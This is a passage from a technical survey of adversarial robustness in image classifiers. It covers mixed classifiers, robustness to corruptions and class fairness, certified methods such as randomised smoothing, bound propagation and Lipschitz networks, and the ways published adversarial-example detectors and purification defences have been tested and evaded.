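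A team can combine a standard and a robust classifier instead of choosing one. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) runs both on every input and takes a weighted average of their probabilities. This works because robust classifiers tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Even their correct answers on attacked images are usually more confident than their mistakes on ordinary ones.

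The standard classifier adds 1 − α to the score of its preferred class only, while the robust classifier adds α times its probability for each class to that class's score. When the two prefer different classes, the robust classifier's choice is certain to win if its probability exceeds that of the robust classifier's second choice by more than (1 − α)/α.

For example, if α is 0.8, the required lead is 0.25. On an ordinary picture of a truck, the robust classifier wrongly gives "ship" 0.45 and "truck" 0.35. This lead of 0.10 is too small, so the standard classifier's correct answer, "truck", becomes the final output. On an attacked picture of a ship, the standard classifier's answer is "truck", but the robust one gives "ship" 0.60 and "truck" 0.30. This lead of 0.30 is large enough, so the final output is "ship".

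Bai and colleagues improve the mixture by adjusting the robust classifier's scores so that its confident answers become more confident and its uncertain ones more uncertain. They choose the adjustment's three parameters and α together by searching over 512 combinations, so neither network needs further training.

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: standard | 98.5% | 0.0% |
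| CIFAR-10: robust | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-10: mixed | 95.2% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-100: standard | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100: robust | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-100: mixed | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| ImageNet: standard | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet: robust | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet: mixed | 81.5% | 58.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the mixture makes fewer errors than either of its parts when attackers alter between about 4.5% and 59% of inputs. Below that range the standard classifier alone is better, and above it the robust one is. The strongest result is on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rises by almost 8 points on ordinary images and falls by less than 1 under attack. The mixture needs about 25% more computation than the robust classifier on CIFAR-10, and twice as much on ImageNet.

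A single vote has no useful gradient, so the design could easily have masked gradients. Bai and colleagues therefore gave the attack a smooth substitute for the mixture. When they left the score adjustment fully in place, the CIFAR-100 model appeared to have 43.0% robust accuracy. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, then found 12 vulnerable images that the gradient-based attacks had missed. When they bypassed most of the adjustment, measured robust accuracy fell to 41.8% and Square Attack found no additional vulnerable images. This is good evidence against masking, although the designers ran these tests themselves.

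### Fog, blur and noise

If adversarial training also protected against natural distribution shift, the lost accuracy might be worth accepting even without attackers. Researchers often test this with CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that the effect of adversarial training depends on the kind of corruption.

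| CIFAR-10 images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| Changed contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 80.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% |
| Average over all corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% |

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) had already reported large losses of accuracy on severe fog and contrast changes. Yin and colleagues attribute the pattern to the scale of detail each corruption affects. Noise and most blurs alter fine detail, which adversarial training teaches a network to ignore. Fog and contrast changes alter broad areas of light and dark, which the network then relies on more. This explanation is incomplete, because training on random noise with the same mix of scales as fog made a network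 worse at recognising foggy images.

Accuracy also depends on the perturbation budget used in training. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, measured 74.5% accuracy on corrupted images after standard training, 82.7% after adversarial training with a budget of 1/255, and 73.8% with the usual 8/255. The small budget lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points. It also made the network's confidence more reliable, reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy on corrupted images from 16.6% to 10.8%. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, though, accuracy on corrupted images rose by less than a point.

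Other methods are often better for this purpose. Yin and colleagues trained a network with AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image transformations. It averaged 86.1% on the corruptions and was slightly more accurate than the standard network on unaltered images. AutoAugment is probably a good starting point for a team worried about weather but not attackers.

The benefit can be much larger on medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial training cut accuracy on ordinary tissue images from 88.6% to 76.1%, but raised it on corrupted ones from 24.9% to 45.8%. On retinal scans, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.6% on ordinary images and rose from 27.7% to 60.9% on corrupted ones. Chest X-rays for pneumonia were an exception. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels and the corruptions were artificial.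 Mouton and colleagues also did not try training on corrupted images, which might have closed much of the gap.

Adversarial training may, however, make a classifier less robust to shifts in what the pictures contain. Suppose 95% of the cows in a training set stand on grass, and the classifier later has to recognise cows on beaches. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) describes evidence that adversarial training can reduce robustness when the training data contain misleading correlations like this. One plausible reason is that a tiny change can't remove a green background, so adversarial training doesn't reduce the classifier's reliance on it.

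### Which classes lose most?

Some classes can also lose much more accuracy than the average. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared error rates on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class.

| Error rate | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images, standard training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Unaltered images, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
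| Attacked images, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

Ordinary accuracy fell by 23.5 points for cats and only 4.3 for cars, yet protection against adversarial inputs improved far more for cars. The relative losses look more even, since the error rate roughly tripled for both classes. The gap between the classes might therefore be a side effect of lower accuracy overall.

Xu and colleagues used a simpler problem to show that this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a single measurement is used to separate two classes. The easy class averages −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class averages 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The threshold with the fewest errors misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class. If an attacker can move each measurement by 0.5, the best threshold shifts towards the hard class. On ordinary inputs, the error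 rate then falls to 2.8% for the easy class and rises to 14.9% for the hard one, while the average barely changes, from 8.5% to 8.8%. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, however, accuracy fell even on the easy classes, so both effects probably contribute.

Later research suggests the problem is general. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found gaps between classes across many datasets and network designs, and adversarial training seemed to widen them. According to *GF-Score* (2026), robust accuracy can differ by more than 30 points between classes. If the classes were groups of people, a gap this large would also be unfair.

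Developers can give the worst classes more weight in training, as Xu and colleagues propose, but *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* found that this reduced overall accuracy or robustness. Newer methods may do better. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the method in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) had 54.7% accuracy on the worst class and 74.8% on average, compared with 49.3% and 74.2% for an earlier method. The worst class was still 20 points below the average.

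## Can robustness be proved?

Testing a classifier with attacks gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. For some classifiers and some images, a developer can prove that no change within a certain distance, called the certified radius, alters the answer. Developers can prove less robustness than adversarial training appears to achieve, and their proofs usually cover smaller changes. Classifiers designed to allow such proofs are also often less accurate.

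Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right with such a proof. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both for a CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 2/255 in the L∞ norm. The classifier was right on 65.8% of images under attack and provably right on 62.6%. The difference is the 3.2% of images that the classifier got right under attack but that the verifier could not prove robust, so its robustness on them is unknown.

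### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to certify a classifier of any design without examining its inner workings. The method has five steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify every noisy copy with an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier.
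3. Take the most common answer as the answer of the "smoothed" classifier.
4. From the count, calculate p, a lower bound on the probability that the base classifier gives this answer for a random noisy copy.
5. If p is above one half, certify the answer within an L2 radius of R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Otherwise, give no answer.

Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to choose the class and 100,000 new ones to estimate p. Using the same copies for both would bias the estimate towards whichever class had come out ahead by chance.

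Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base classifier labels 87,350 of 100,000 noisy copies "ship". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of that label is at least 0.87. Φ⁻¹(0.87) is about 1.13, so the certified radius R is about 0.56. On an image with 3,072 values, the noise has a typical L2 size of about 28, roughly 50 times the certified radius, so it masks any change an attacker could make within that radius.

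An ordinary classifier would do badly on such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on images with the same amount of noise.

### Why the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p)

The noisy copies of an image x form a cloud around it. If an attacker moves the image by δ, the whole cloud moves by δ. When δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share of copies that the base classifier assigns to each class can't change much.

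The worst possible base classifier determines how much they could change. It answers "ship" for a share p of the old cloud, but for as little of the new one as possible. It therefore answers "ship" at the points that become rarer by the largest factor after the move, which are those furthest in the direction opposite to the attacker's. For two normal clouds with the same spread, how much rarer a point becomes depends only on its position along that direction, so the worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Cohen and colleagues prove this with an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.

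Since a share p of the old cloud lies on the "ship" side, the boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the worst classifier still answers "ship" with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This is above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a change of size 0.4 leaves the probability of "ship" at at least 63%. A change of 0.6 could reduce it to 47%, and the smoothed classifier might then give another answer.

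Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the base classifier might have this flat boundary. A real network probably doesn't have one, so its answers may well stay the same somewhat beyond the certified radius.

### A small guarantee for each pixel

The certified radius of 0.56 is an L2 distance. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values by ε, the L2 size of the change is ε√3,072, or about 55.4ε. The certificate therefore covers every L∞ change only up to 0.56/55.4, or about 2.6/255. The usual budget of 8/255 would need an L2 radius of 1.74. With σ still at 0.5, reaching that radius would require the base classifier to misclassify no more than about one noisy copy in 4,000.

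More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but makes the copies harder to recognise. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 agree, p is only certain to be above about 0.9999, so the radius can't exceed 3.8σ.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 0.5 with one classifier and 37% at a radius of 1.0 with another. When no certificate was required, the classifiers were right on 67% and 57% of images. A radius of 1.0 covers changes of eight levels to each of 1,000 pixel values. But an ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, and if all of them change equally, a radius of 0.5 covers a change of only about a third of a level to each.

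Each ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. An answer without a certificate took 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies, but with so few copies the classifier gave no answer for 12% of images. An attacker can also prevent an answer by finding a change within the certified radius that splits the vote almost evenly. The classifier then gives no answer instead of a wrong one, which may be enough for the attacker.

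### Removing the noise first

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, made smoothing much more effective without training anything. They used an existing diffusion model to remove the noise from each noisy copy, then ran an existing image classifier on the result. The proof still holds because the base classifier can be any function, including a denoiser followed by a network.

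Carlini and colleagues ran the diffusion model for a single step instead of the usual hundreds, which was faster and made the classifier more accurate. They suggest that the extra steps add new noise and fill in details that may be wrong, which can destroy information about the original picture.

At a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues raised certified accuracy to 71.1%, from a previous best of 57%. At a radius of 3.0, their method certified only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier classifier. The comparison is not quite fair to the earlier methods, because theirs used models trained on extra data.

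The method is also slow. Carlini and colleagues report that denoising and classifying one ImageNet image takes 1.5 seconds on an A100, a powerful data-centre chip. At that rate, the 10,000 noisy copies used for a single certificate would take about four hours. CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, and 100,000 copies take about two minutes.

Later methods have kept the diffusion model. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces some of the remaining errors to the diffusion model's inaccurate estimates of the noise, which produce images slightly unlike those the classifier was trained on. Training the classifier to handle these images gave the best L2 results at the time on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also starts from diffusion denoising but varies the amount of noise from image to image.

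### Interval bounds

Another approach is to calculate what each layer of a network could output for any allowed input. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, replaces each value the network computes with an interval that is certain to contain it. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) established the method as a way to train networks.

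Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons:

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Taking the larger of zero and a sum is called a ReLU, and most image networks contain a great many of them. Suppose that the score for "ship" minus the score for "truck" is

s = a − b − 0.75.

If both inputs of an image are 0.5, then a is 1, b is 0 and s is 0.25, so the network classifies the image as "ship". An attacker may change each input by up to 0.1, to anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

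The sum x₁ + x₂ then lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does a. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so b lies between 0 and 0.2. The lower bound on s is therefore 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.75 = −0.15. This is negative, so the method can't rule out an attack.

However, no attack exists. The calculation combined the lowest value of a with the highest value of b, but a is 0.8 only when both inputs are 0.4, and then b is 0. The method did not account for the fact that both neurons depend on the same inputs.

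In a real network, this kind of error grows with every layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for intervals in a layer with weights W. The midpoints pass through the layer as usual, and the half-widths r become |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs with weights of 0.03 or −0.03, its interval can be 30 times as wide as each input's. After three such layers, it can be 27,000 times as wide.

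Developers deal with this by training the network to minimise the loss for the worst scores that the intervals allow, which pushes it towards weights that keep the intervals narrow. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, all the best recent methods of training a network for certification are based on this idea. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes how to apply it to more than two classes by finding a lower bound on the correct class's lead over each of the others.

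### Tighter bounds and branching

A verifier can do better by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. In the example, a is simply x₁ + x₂, because that sum is always positive. The other neuron may be on or off. Its value is 0 when x₁ − x₂ is −0.2 and 0.2 when x₁ − x₂ is 0.2, and in between it never rises above the straight line joining those two points:

b ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1.

Putting this line in place of b gives

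s ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.85,

which is lowest when both inputs are 0.4, at −0.05. The bound has improved by 0.1 but is still negative.

The verifier can now split the problem by whether the second neuron is on or off. If it is off, b is 0 and s is x₁ + x₂ − 0.75, which is at least 0.05. If it is on, b is x₁ − x₂ and s is 2x₂ − 0.75, which is also at least 0.05. The lead is positive in both cases, so the network always answers "ship".

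This method, called branch and bound, will either prove that a network is robust around an image or find an input that fools it, given enough time. But each uncertain neuron may double the number of cases, so 20 can produce about a million. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. No known method can therefore avoid very long running times in the worst case.

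### The 2026 verification competition

Verifiers compete every year at VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results, from July 2026, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. It adjusts the slopes of the lines to make the bounds as tight as possible, and runs on graphics processors.

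In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple entrant searched for counterexamples with projected gradient descent, then tried straight-line bounds without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs, so the more elaborate methods help mainly with proofs.

Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 problems to the third-placed tool's 2,679. Two developers built Vibecheck in two months by having an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write the software.

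These totals don't mean that verifiers can handle 94% of images, because many of the problems concern aircraft, power grids or control systems, and the organisers accept only problems that fit a time limit. Most of the image classifiers in the competition have at most a few million parameters. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000, and for these the verifiers had to consider changes of only 1/255. One network with 138 million parameters appears in just 18 problems, some of which let the attacker change only one pixel.

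Time limits also affect certified accuracy. One of the competition's organisers trained six classifiers with interval bounds and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it certified 66.0% of images for the smaller of two networks and timed out on 6.6%. For the wider network, it certified 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%. The wider network might be more robust, but α,β-CROWN could not prove it in the time allowed.

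### Networks that cannot change quickly

A developer can avoid most of this work by building a network whose scores can't change quickly. A function F has a Lipschitz constant of L if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. In the L2 norm, the leading class then stays ahead for any change smaller than

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2).

The √2 is there because the attacker can lower one score while raising the other. If L is 1 and "ship" leads "truck" by 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.35. Calculating this radius takes one run of the network.

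Almost every ordinary network without attention layers also has a Lipschitz constant, but it is usually enormous or unknown. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit, which is about a million for 20 layers that can each double a change. With a limit that high, even a large lead guarantees very little robustness. Brau and colleagues give the example of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network whose leading class was ahead by 10.2 but lost its lead after a change of only 0.07. On the same image, a network with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, which requires a lead of only about 0.34.

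Developers mostly keep the constant at 1 by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it. They also have to train for a large lead. Otherwise, Brau and colleagues warn, every certificate will be correct but close to zero.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design up to 2 billion parameters. Earlier networks learned unconstrained numbers and converted them into orthogonal matrices at every step, which was slow. LipNeXt's training method keeps the matrices almost exactly orthogonal as it changes them, and corrects the small remaining errors after each pass through the data. The network also replaces convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring parts of an image, with sideways shifts, which can't stretch anything.

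On ImageNet, LipNeXt raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 14.2% to 22.4%. At the much smaller radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, it reached 41.2%, slightly above the 40.7% of an earlier network with 86 million parameters that was trained with extra computer-generated images.

Smoothing, like a Lipschitz network, limits how quickly the output can change, but it does this with added noise rather than through the network's design. Averaging over the noise guarantees that Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability changes by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ, whatever the base classifier is. Smoothing therefore works on transformers, whose attention layers have no Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with Lipschitz certificates as large as those of convolutional networks, but Carlini and colleagues certified transformers with smoothing.

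### Which method proves most?

| | Guarantee | Cost of one certificate | Size of image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Wrong with a probability of at most 0.1% | 10,000 to 100,000 runs | 857 million parameters, including the denoiser |
| Branch and bound | Certain | Up to 1,000 seconds or more, sometimes with no result | Usually a few million parameters |
| Lipschitz network | Certain | One run | 2 billion parameters |

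The next table gives certified accuracies for some of the best classifiers of each kind. The two Lipschitz rows for CIFAR-10 describe a network trained with extra generated images.

| Classifier | Images | Norm and radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing with denoising, Carlini and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 0.5 | 82.8% | 71.1% |
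| Smoothing with denoising, Carlini and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 77.1% | 54.3% |
| Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing with denoising, Carlini and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 91.2% | 65.5% |
| Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Interval training and α,β-CROWN, Ladner and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
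| Interval training and α,β-CROWN, Ladner and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Smoothing and Lipschitz networks are the leading methods for certifying L2 robustness, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). Smoothing is well ahead at larger radii. On CIFAR-10, it certified more images at a radius of 0.5 than LipNeXt, a Lipschitz network, did at 0.42. On ImageNet, it certified more than twice as many as LipNeXt at a radius of 1.0. Smoothing is probably the better choice for a team that can wait minutes or hours for a certificate, but a team that needs a certificate with every answer has to use a Lipschitz network.

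Smoothing is also competitive for small L∞ changes. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 0.5 covers every L∞ change of up to 2.3/255, so the 65.5% in the table also applies at 2/255. The verified network reached 66.0% there, with lower clean accuracy. Covering every change of up to 8/255 would require an L2 radius of 1.74, and smoothing certified only 35.5% of images even at 1.0. The verified network also reached 35.5% at 8/255, but this isn't the record, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the clear leaders at that budget.

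All of these figures are well below those for adversarial training. The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier is right on 75.3% of images under attack at 8/255, more than twice the share proved for the verified network. Weak proofs explain little of this gap. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* lists a network trained with interval bounds that was right on 35.4% of images under attack at 8/255 and provably right on 35.3%, so better proofs could have added only about 0.1 percentage points. Training the network to be easy to verify left it less robust than adversarial training would have.

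### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate applies to one image. A certified accuracy of 71% is measured on a set of test images. A new image needs its own certificate, and the method may fail to provide one.

A certificate also applies to only one norm. The Lipschitz network proposed in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* had a certified accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.14, but classified only 21.0% of images correctly under an L∞ attack at 8/255. The certificates were all still valid, because the attack made changes much larger than they covered. For the same reason, an L2 certificate offers little protection against a patch or a rotated image.

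A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. If a classifier calls a diseased scan "healthy", a certificate proves only that it would also call every very similar scan "healthy". Researchers measuring certified accuracy can exclude such cases because they have the correct labels, but a hospital using the classifier can't. An attacker who exceeds the budget may even push an image so far into the wrong class that the altered image gets its own certificate. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the word "guaranteed" can itself create a security risk, because users may expect more protection than they have.

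Finally, the proof applies to exact numbers, while the software that checks it rounds them and may contain bugs. Brau and colleagues describe an attack on a published certifier for Lipschitz networks. The certifier rated a classifier of handwritten digits as robust on 98.42% of test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, but researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for an even larger share. A common fault is estimating the Lipschitz constant with a method that approaches the true value from below. If the method stops early, the constant is too small, which makes the certified radius too large.

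Verifiers also make mistakes. At VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect or unsupported result for α,β-CROWN, none for Vibecheck and 94 for the fourth-placed tool. The organisers can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such test for a claim that no counterexample exists. They hope to eventually require every verifier to produce a proof that other software can check.

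## Can attacks be detected or cleaned out of the input?

Adversarial training and most certified methods need a specially trained classifier, whereas detection and purification leave the classifier unchanged and act on its inputs. A detector rejects inputs that look suspicious, while purification processes every input to try to remove any perturbation before classification. Both can work well against attackers who don't know about them, but attackers who do know have defeated most of these defences. The best recent results come from small tests by the defences' own designers.

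### What detectors look for

A detector needs a measurable difference between attacked and ordinary inputs. Developers can run statistical tests for this difference on the pixel values or on the values inside the network. For example, a developer can record the internal values that ordinary pictures of ships produce, and reject any new image classified as a ship if its values are far from all of the recorded ones. Other developers train a second network to tell attacked images from ordinary ones.

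Feature squeezing, which Weilin Xu and colleagues published in 2018, compares a classifier's predictions on an image and on a simplified copy. The detector makes the copy by, for example, smoothing the image or rounding each colour value to one of eight levels instead of 256. An ordinary image should get similar probabilities in both versions. If the classifier gives "truck" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.2 for the copy, its prediction probably depended on fine detail that the simplification removed, so the detector rejects the image.

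An operator can also monitor sequences of queries. An attacker who can't see the model's gradients may need hundreds of queries to find one adversarial example, and most are slight variations on a single image. Ordinary users rarely send such sequences, so the operator can block accounts that submit too many near-copies. Monitoring doesn't stop an attacker who prepares the image on a substitute model and submits it once, and an attacker with many accounts can divide the queries among them.

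### Ten detectors and how they failed

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods from seven papers and evaded all of them. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was present. One of them, a network that reads the classifier's internal values, caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, its best version caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

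The statistical tests did little better. One checks whether two sets of images come from the same source, and it could not tell 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images from ordinary ones. Another separated attacked handwritten digits from real ones, but only because the borders of the real images are completely black and the attack had made them very slightly grey. It found no difference on colour photographs, and an attacker could evade it on digits by leaving the borders alone.

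Carlini and Wagner treated "attacked" as an extra class so that a single attack could fool both a classifier and a detector. They calculated its score by adding one to the detector's score and multiplying the result by the classifier's highest score. The detector's score is positive when it would reject the image. If the classifier's highest score is 5, "attacked" scores 6 when the detector's score is 0.2 and 4 when it is −0.2. An attack that makes "truck" score higher than every other class, including "attacked", therefore gets the image classified as a truck without the detector rejecting it.

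The table shows how large a change the attacker needed on handwritten digits for five of the methods.

| Detection method | Average L2 change needed |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05 |
| Blur the image before classifying it | 2.05 |
| Train the classifier with an extra class for attacked images | 2.26 |
| Train a separate network to spot attacks | 2.31 |
| Switch off random parts of the network and check whether its answers vary | 3.68 |
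| Compare internal values with those of training images | 3.81 |

The last two methods forced attackers to make changes that people might begin to notice. But on CIFAR-10, comparing internal values didn't work at all, because 80% of attacked images looked more typical of their new class than the originals did of theirs. Switching off random parts of the network worked best there. Attackers had to make changes about five times as large, but these were still invisible.

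Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on that method left 60% of the attacked images detectable, and the method would have looked even better if they had stopped there. They then searched for changes that fooled many random versions of the network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. Keeping a detector's parameters secret doesn't help much either. When they trained their own copy of one detector on different data and attacked the copy, 98% of the resulting digits also fooled the original.

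### A robust detector would imply a robust classifier

Detection seems easier than classification, because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is limited. Suppose a classifier with a built-in detector is robust at distance ε. It classifies the original image correctly, and for every altered version within ε it either gives the right answer or rejects the image. Anyone could then build an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at distance ε/2:

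1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, give its answer.
2. If it rejects the input, search all images within ε/2 of the input for one that it accepts, and give its answer for that image.

This works because the attacker has moved the image by at most ε/2, so the original is within the search area and the search is certain to find at least one acceptable image. Any image it finds is within ε/2 of the input, which is within ε/2 of the original. The image found is therefore within ε of the original, where the detector never accepts a wrong answer.

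Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the recipient can detect up to two errors but correct only one. With one error, 000 might become 010, which is still closer to 000 than to 111.

The search in the second step would take far too long on real images, so the construction is no use as a defence. Tramèr uses it to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. The reported results for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a much more robust classifier than anyone had built. The table lists four of these 12, and its last row shows one of the two exceptions.

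| Images | Detector's claim | Best real classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9 | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% at an L∞ distance of 26/255 | 44% |
| ImageNet | 76% at an L∞ distance of 10/255 | 30% |
| ImageNet, feature squeezing | 67% at an L2 distance of 1.0 | 54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66% at an L∞ distance of 8/255 | 79% |

None of the 12 papers claimed a breakthrough in robust classification, although their results implied one. Tramèr's explanation is that most designers had tested their defences only against fixed attacks, and the rest had probably used adaptive attacks that were too weak.

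The theorem doesn't prove that any of these claims is false, because a classifier with unlimited computing time might be much more robust than today's. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness without more data, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did. This is a judgement about current methods, but certified results support it. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255, which is twice the distance at nearly the same accuracy.

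Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any input too close to a boundary between classes, including many ordinary inputs. The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, with a robust accuracy of about 75% at 8/255, would give a detector robust to changes of up to 16/255. But the detector would accept and correctly classify only about 75% of ordinary images, while the classifier alone correctly classifies 93.6%.

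### 10,000 alarms for 95 attacks

Even a detector that catches nearly every attack can be hard to use when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It therefore raises 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each alarm would need about 84 hours to check them all.

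| Attacks per million inputs | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

If 100 inputs in a million were attacks, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than one ordinary input in 10,000 for at least half its alarms to be real. Carlini and Wagner recommend that designers report how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs. This is sensible for comparing detectors, but many services would need a much lower rate of false alarms. Few of the ten detectors came close to even a 1% false alarm rate on photographs. Two had to flag 40% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images to catch 70% of attacks.

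The 95% detection rate is also less dependable than the false alarm rate. An attacker who adapts to the detector may reduce detection to almost zero, while false alarms continue at the same rate.

### Compression and blurring

Purification never rejects an input, so it raises no false alarms. The simplest methods remove fine detail, which contains much of a typical perturbation. JPEG compression stores this detail less precisely because people hardly notice the loss, and blurring replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood.

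In Carlini and Wagner's tests, blurring restored the right answer for 80% of attacked digits when the attacker didn't expect it. But blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which is the same calculation as one extra layer at the start of the network. An attacker who includes this layer when calculating the gradient can fool the network without making a larger change than before. Compression has no usable gradient, but an attacker can approximate one, as Athalye and colleagues did when they defeated a defence based on input transformations.

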